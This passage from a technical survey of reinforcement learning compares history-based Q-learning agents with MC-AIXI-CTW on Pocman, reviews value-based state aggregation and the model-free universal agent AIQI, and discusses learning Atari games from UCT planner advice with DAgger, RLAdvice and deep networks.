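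On Tiger, the old and new cost functions led to trees of the same size, so the saving there came from the linear features, not the new cost function. These trees are much smaller than the 39-state tree of 2011 because they branched on observations alone. The maze gives better evidence for the new cost function, because hQL learned faster than ΦMDP while searching the same kind of tree. In both problems, the reward sometimes dropped suddenly because the agent had switched to a new map and did not yet know how to act in some of its states.

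### Pocman

Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, is much larger. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze and receives 16 bits at each step. The bits encode walls, food and ghosts in each of the four directions, the smell of food at three distances, and whether a power pill is active. The reward is 10 for eating a food pellet, 100 for clearing the maze, −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall, and −50 for being caught by a ghost. One split in an ordinary suffix tree would create 65,536 branches, one for each possible observation. FAhQL, with bit selectors and a memory of four observations, has only 128 tests to choose from.

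Daswani and colleagues compared FAhQL with MC-AIXI-CTW, which had the best results on Pocman at the time. MC-AIXI-CTW ran out of memory after 100,000 steps with its published settings, a memory of 96 bits and a planning horizon of four steps, so they halved both.

| Agent | Cores | Memory | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits | 8 | 32 GB | 60 hours | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 hours | 350,000 |
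| FAhQL | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 hours | 350,000 |

FAhQL used about 1/36 as much memory as the 48-bit agent and finished almost three times as fast on an eighth of the cores. The paper's conclusion gives the saving as 20 times, which doesn't match these figures. Daswani and colleagues described the rewards as comparable. A year later, in their review of the field, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter wrote that hQL had outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman. In the thesis abstract, Daswani also says it performed better.

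The 2013 experiment supports the more modest description of the rewards. It consisted of a single run, so the role of luck in any difference is unknown, and the rival had half its usual memory and lookahead. Daswani and colleagues argue that this limit may have helped the rival, since a player can do well by avoiding adjacent walls and ghosts and eating adjacent food. That is plausible, but the full-sized agent stopped too early to test it. Both agents also explored heavily. By the published schedule, more than a third of actions were still random after 100,000 steps and about 3% at the end. These doubts don't affect the memory result, because the saving is so large.

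CTMRL, the agent from Nguyen's thesis that rebuilds its trees in every loop, had also played Pocman, but it needed 100 million steps, nearly 300 times as many as FAhQL.

The 2014 review notes, however, that an agent with a model can make better use of limited data than one without, because it can evaluate any policy by planning. The review also mentions an agent that nobody had yet tested, which learns a model but chooses its map by the value-based cost.

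### The cost of keeping the whole history

Besides the random search over maps, Daswani names one other major problem that the thesis leaves open, which is that the agent has to store its history uncompressed. It can't keep only the sequence of states, because a new map may depend on details that the old map discarded. Pocman's 16-bit observations take up little storage, but the agent has to go through the history again for each candidate map, and the history grows with every step.

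In the Pocman run, Daswani and colleagues limited the history to 100,000 steps, deleting the oldest 10,000 whenever it grew beyond that. This kept memory use constant, and they judged 100,000 steps enough for the values to converge. However, the agent loses any evidence about events that last occurred before the cutoff, and the consistency argument no longer applies because it relies on an ever longer history to outweigh the penalty. They also made one pass of Q-learning per candidate instead of several, and changed the map every 200 steps instead of every 100.

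### When states that predict value are enough

After the experiments, Hutter's *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) strengthened the case for value-based states by showing that states can support nearly optimal behaviour without being Markov. The method merges two histories when each action has nearly the same optimal value in both, even if they lead to different observations. The agent then solves an artificial MDP built on the merged states. Majeed and Hutter's *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this with Markov states, which must predict everything. If the agent's camera improves, a Markov map needs more states to predict the sharper image, even if the extra detail is irrelevant to reward.

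Hutter's approach also limits how many states are necessary. The limit depends on the number of actions, the discount factor and the acceptable loss, but not otherwise on the environment. It exists because action values can be rounded. If each action's value is rounded to one of ten levels, four actions give at most $10^4$ combinations, each of which can serve as a state. With 18 actions there are up to $10^{18}$, so the limit grows exponentially with the number of actions. Majeed and Hutter reduced this growth by having the agent pick its action through a series of yes-or-no choices. The agent must then plan over more steps, but the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

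An agent must be able to learn the values of its states, and the classical proof that Q-learning converges assumes those states are Markov. Majeed and Hutter extended it in 2018 to states whose histories all share the same optimal action values. Majeed's *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this result and tests it on small examples, one of which reduces a process that depends on its complete history to three non-Markov states. The result is close to what hQL needs, since hQL looks for states that predict value. But the theorem assumes a fixed map, while hQL changes its map as it learns. Majeed proves what an agent can achieve with a suitable map and offers ideas that future algorithms for finding one could build on.

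Real maps will usually merge some histories whose values differ. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) bound the resulting loss of reward using the map's distortion, which is the largest difference in optimal action value between two histories that share a state. Their agent runs Q-learning with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans further ahead as it gathers data. In any environment, its long-run loss of reward per step is at most four times the distortion, provided that the best policy based on the states has a finite averaging time, meaning that its average reward converges at a bounded rate. The time the agent needs to reach this level of performance depends on the number of states and the averaging time, but not on the complexity of the environment.

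Dong and colleagues give the example of a service station where fast service costs \$0.50 per step and each customer pays \$1. Slow service is free but hurts the station's reputation, because new arrivals depend on the longest wait among the last dozen customers. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, so it isn't Markov. The Q-learning agent still learned that fast service brings in more customers, while two simpler agents stayed with slow service, although one of them occasionally tried fast service. Dong and colleagues also keep the map fixed, but acknowledge that an agent could benefit from adapting it.

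### A universal agent that predicts returns

In the theory of universal agents, every established optimal agent, including AIXI, had used a model of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved that an optimal agent doesn't need one. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts its return, the discounted sum of rewards over the next $H$ steps. It keeps a weighted mixture of many return predictors and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except on a small fraction τ of steps, when it acts at random.

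A return is known only $H$ steps later, so a single predictor used at every step would always lack the most recent returns. Kim and Lee solve this by rotating through $N$ mixtures, with $N$ at least $H$. Each mixture predicts every $N$th return, so the last return it predicted is known before it predicts again.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen ε of the optimum and stays there, with probability one. The proof assumes a "grain of truth": each mixture must include a predictor that gives the true probabilities of the agent's returns. Those returns depend on the agent's future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the assumption is self-referential. They show that a suitable class exists if the predictors can use a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves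 use the device.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible return, the theorem also requires a horizon of 917 steps, at least 1,307 mixtures, and a random action at most once in 10,000 steps. The experiments used horizons of only 2 to 12 steps, as many mixtures as steps, and a minimum exploration rate of 1%.

For these experiments, Kim and Lee used context tree weighting, the method behind MC-AIXI-CTW, to predict returns instead of observations. They tested AIQI and MC-AIXI-CTW with eight random seeds on Kuhn poker, the 4×4 grid and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time on all three, because it doesn't simulate future steps before each action. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation, and Kim and Lee had cut its simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable.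 All three problems are much smaller than Pocman.

AIQI and hQL both predict value without a model, but hQL uses one map at a time, while AIQI averages over all its predictors and so needs no annealing. Unlike hQL, AIQI learns from observed returns, so its values describe the policy that produced the data. Kim and Lee construct a case where this makes its values misleading. An episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses one particular action at every step, 0 if it starts with that action but later deviates, and something in between if it starts with any other action. The data come from a policy that picks its first action at random and usually deviates after starting with the right one. AIQI therefore assigns a lower value to starting with the right action than to starting with another. Q-learning assumes the best available action at each later step, so if its states recorded the actions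 taken so far, it could learn from the same data that completing the sequence gives the highest reward.

Context tree weighting updates its counts as each symbol arrives, so AIQI also avoids the repeated passes through a stored history that hQL requires. The context trees can still grow very large, as they did on Pocman, where the 96-bit version of MC-AIXI-CTW ran out of memory at 32 GB.

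## Learning Atari games from a planner's value estimates

FAhQL could explore Pocman by acting at random, because walls, food and ghosts appear all over the maze. In a much larger environment, random actions may never reach the situations that matter, so the agent has to explore systematically. To do that, it needs a good representation to distinguish new situations from familiar ones that merely look different. But it can find a good representation only from the data that systematic exploration would provide. The failed T-maze runs were a small example of this circular problem, because a bad map kept the agent away from the reward.

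Daswani avoids this circularity by changing the problem. During a training phase, the agent can query an oracle for the value of any action in any state. It uses the answers to learn an approximate value function, then has to play without the oracle.

### The games and the planner

Daswani tested this idea on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues had introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home video console of the 1970s and 80s. The program receives the screen, chooses joystick actions, and gets its reward from the game's score. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter explained in their 2014 review that they moved to Atari because several algorithms now did equally well on the small problems that Veness and colleagues had used for MC-AIXI-CTW, so those problems were no longer useful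 for comparing them. Atari games are harder, but the console's limited memory and processing power keep them manageable.

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, according to *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014). That makes 235,200 bits per observation, compared with 16 in Pocman. The agent can take up to 18 actions: four directions, firing, doing nothing, and combinations of these.

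The first learning agents on ALE used hand-designed features. The simplest set divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and has a yes-or-no feature for whether each colour appears in each tile, which gives 28,672 features. The agents learned weights for these features with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

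UCT, the planning method in MC-AIXI-CTW, scored far higher on the same games. It needs no features and no learned model, because it can use the emulator itself to try out actions from the present position. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, describe how it chooses which actions to simulate. At a state $s$, $d$ steps into a simulation, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

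$$\bar{R}(s,d,a) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s,d)}{n(s,d,a)}}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average return that followed this action in earlier simulations, $n(s,d)$ is the number of visits to this point, and $n(s,d,a)$ is the number of times the planner tried $a$ there. After 100 visits, an action with 50 trials gets a bonus of 0.30 and an action with four trials gets 1.07, so the planner keeps checking actions it has rarely tried. When the simulations end, the averages at the present position are UCT's value estimates for all the available actions, which makes UCT a natural oracle.

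UCT is too slow to play the games at normal speed. For most games, Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of up to 300 steps before every move, for a total of up to 3 million steps. Each move took seconds, while the console shows 60 frames per second. UCT also reads the game's state from the emulator's memory, which a human player can't do.

The gap between UCT and the learning agents could have arisen because the features were too crude to represent good play, or because SARSA had failed to find the right weights for adequate features. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter reasoned that better learning algorithms would help little if the features were the problem. An oracle supplies the values, so the agent doesn't have to discover them and the features can be tested separately.

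### Why copying the planner's games is not enough

UCT's games contain few examples of how to recover from bad positions, because a good planner rarely reaches them. This is a problem for the obvious way to use UCT, which is to record its games and train a policy to make the same moves.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how the copy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a game lasts $T$ steps and the copy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the positions the expert reaches. Its first mistake may take it to a position the expert never reached, where it hasn't learned what to do and may keep making mistakes until the game ends. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and one error per 1,000 decisions, that is up to 10 mistakes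 per game, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from the learner's own games:

1. The expert plays, and the learner trains on its moves.
2. The learner plays, and the expert names the action it would have taken in each state the learner visits.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains again, and returns to step 2.

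After several rounds, DAgger returns the policy that does best on separate test games. The examples now include the positions that the learner's mistakes lead to. Apart from a constant, the learner's extra loss compared with the expert is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where ε is now the best available policy's error rate on the collected states and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to the length of the game instead of its square. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole game, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

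The difference also appears on Atari. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) used trained game-playing networks as experts and found that the performance of plain copying collapsed in most of six games. DAgger did better than the other existing methods, although it too failed to learn from the expert on Qbert.

Before adopting DAgger, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter tried making UCT choose a worse action with some probability, so that its games would include mistakes. But a learner doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as this randomized UCT, and DAgger collects data on the ones the learner does make.

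### RLAdvice

Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Reinforcement learning with value advice*, replaced DAgger's correct actions with values. Their algorithm, RLAdvice, works in rounds:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted value.
2. It asks the oracle for the values of the actions in the states it has visited.
3. It adds the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
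4. It fits a new regression on all the data, that is, a function that predicts the values from features of the state.
5. It plays again with the policy that this function defines.

Suppose a state offers three actions with values 10, 9.8 and 2. A label naming the best action shows only that the first is right and the other two are wrong. The values also show that choosing the second action loses 0.2, while choosing the third loses 8. The size of the loss matters because a learner with crude features can't always choose the best action.

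The values help even more when the learner can't tell two states apart. This can easily happen on Atari, because the planner works from the console's memory and the learner has only the screen. Suppose a second state looks the same to the learner but has the values reversed, at 2, 9.8 and 10. If both states are equally common, half of the best-action labels are for the first action and half are for the third, and either action earns 6 on average. A regression on the values predicts 6, 9.8 and 6, so the learner takes the second action, which is never labelled best, and earns 9.8.

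Daswani and colleagues tested RLAdvice on three Atari games, using UCT's estimates as the advice, and found it effective. The thesis describes the learned value functions as a simple linear class. This makes the test of the features stricter than the preliminary work in the 2014 review, which used support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. Those can fit complicated curves, and they predicted the values well on the training data, which suggested that the features might not be the problem. But Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter warned that accurate predictions on training data don't guarantee good play, and that a linear function is less expressive.

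The experiment tests whether simple features can represent good play once UCT supplies the right values, not whether an agent could have found those values itself. UCT explores inside the emulator, where it can try thousands of continuations from the same position without penalty. An agent in the T-maze or the locked room has no such simulator. Where one is available, slow planning can already produce good play, and RLAdvice adds a policy that runs quickly and no longer needs the simulator.

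### When the expert's values mislead

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, extended DAgger in nearly the same way. In their example, a car drives near a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A learner that minimises disagreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff, while even a rough estimate of the cost would prevent this.

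Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, can work with an expert who gives no values. The learner plays up to a random moment and tries one action, then the expert plays until the end. The total cost from that moment on gives one training example. UCT is much more convenient because a single search estimates the values of all the actions in a state.

Ross and Bagnell also describe a case in which the expert's values lead the learner to choose badly. A short road runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. Suppose the short road is worth 10 to the expert and the long road 8. The short road is worth 0 to the learner, which isn't skilful enough to drive it and will fall off. The learner still takes the short road, because it chooses by the expert's values, which are calculated as if the expert will drive from then on.

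RLAdvice uses an oracle's estimates of what each action is worth if the best possible play follows. UCT can avoid dangers by simulating millions of steps before each move, but a linear function of screen features probably can't. One remedy is to estimate what each action is worth if the learner itself continues playing. SEARN, an earlier algorithm, does this, but it needs new trial runs whenever the policy changes, which Ross and Bagnell consider impractical for many imitation problems.

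### Deep networks on the same games

Mnih and colleagues had meanwhile approached Atari without an oracle or hand-made features. Their deep Q-network (DQN), from 2013, is a neural network that takes the last four frames of the game and outputs a value for each action. It learns the features and the values together, using a modified form of Q-learning.

Guo and colleagues used DQN's network design but trained it on data from UCT. For each game they collected 800 complete plays and compared three methods. One network learned UCT's action values by regression, and another learned only which action UCT rated highest. The third also learned the highest-rated actions, but used DAgger, in which the partly trained network chose the actions after the first 200 plays and UCT labelled the states it reached. The table gives average scores for agents that took a random action 5% of the time.

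| Game | DQN | Action values | Best actions | Best actions with DAgger | UCT itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 2,405 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 143 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 566 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Qbert | 1,952 | 12,755 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,024 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 441 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

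The DAgger network beat DQN on every game except Pong, where both were close to the maximum of 21. The network took about a ten-thousandth of a second to choose an action. DAgger clearly helped on four games and made little difference on the other three. When Guo and colleagues doubled the number of Enduro games played, the score rose from 601 to 670 with DAgger but only from 558 to 581 without it.

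The results for action values are less encouraging for RLAdvice. The network that learned values scored less than half as much as the one that learned best actions on Beam Rider and Seaquest, and scored slightly higher only on Enduro and Qbert. This may be because regression has to predict the general level of the values as well as the differences between actions. If every action in a state is worth about 500 and the best is ahead by 1, the predictions can be very accurate and still rank the wrong action highest. However, Guo and colleagues did not test action values with DAgger, which is the combination RLAdvice uses, and they planned further work to find out how general the result was.

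Their study also shows that a learner can pick up its oracle's faults. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and can earn a large reward by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. UCT's simulations were too short to reach this reward, so UCT didn't go after divers, and neither did the networks that learned from it.

Researchers later built linear features that reproduce some of the useful properties of DQN's network, and reached competitive scores with them. DQN's success therefore does not show that good play requires a deep network.

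### Learning after the oracle has gone

Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter suggested that an agent could start from the values it had learned from UCT and improve them by ordinary reinforcement learning. This might correct values that are wrong for the learner, such as the narrow road's. The transition turned out to be difficult. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used ALE to test existing methods for moving from a teacher to independent learning. Some were only slightly better than learning from scratch, and others got worse as the teacher's influence faded. The paper's own method, QDagger, combines DAgger with Q-learning and gradually withdraws the teacher.

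Exploration without an oracle remained a separate problem, because even advanced agents mostly explored large environments by undirected trial and error. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes a more systematic method that uses the same features the agent uses to compute its values. Almost every Atari screen differs from all earlier ones in some pixels, so counting visits to exact screens is of little use. The method instead estimates how familiar a screen's features are and gives the agent a bonus for reaching states with unfamiliar features. Its results were among the best at the time on several games where rewards are hard to find, including Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus depends on how informative the features are, so an agent without good features still has to find them first.
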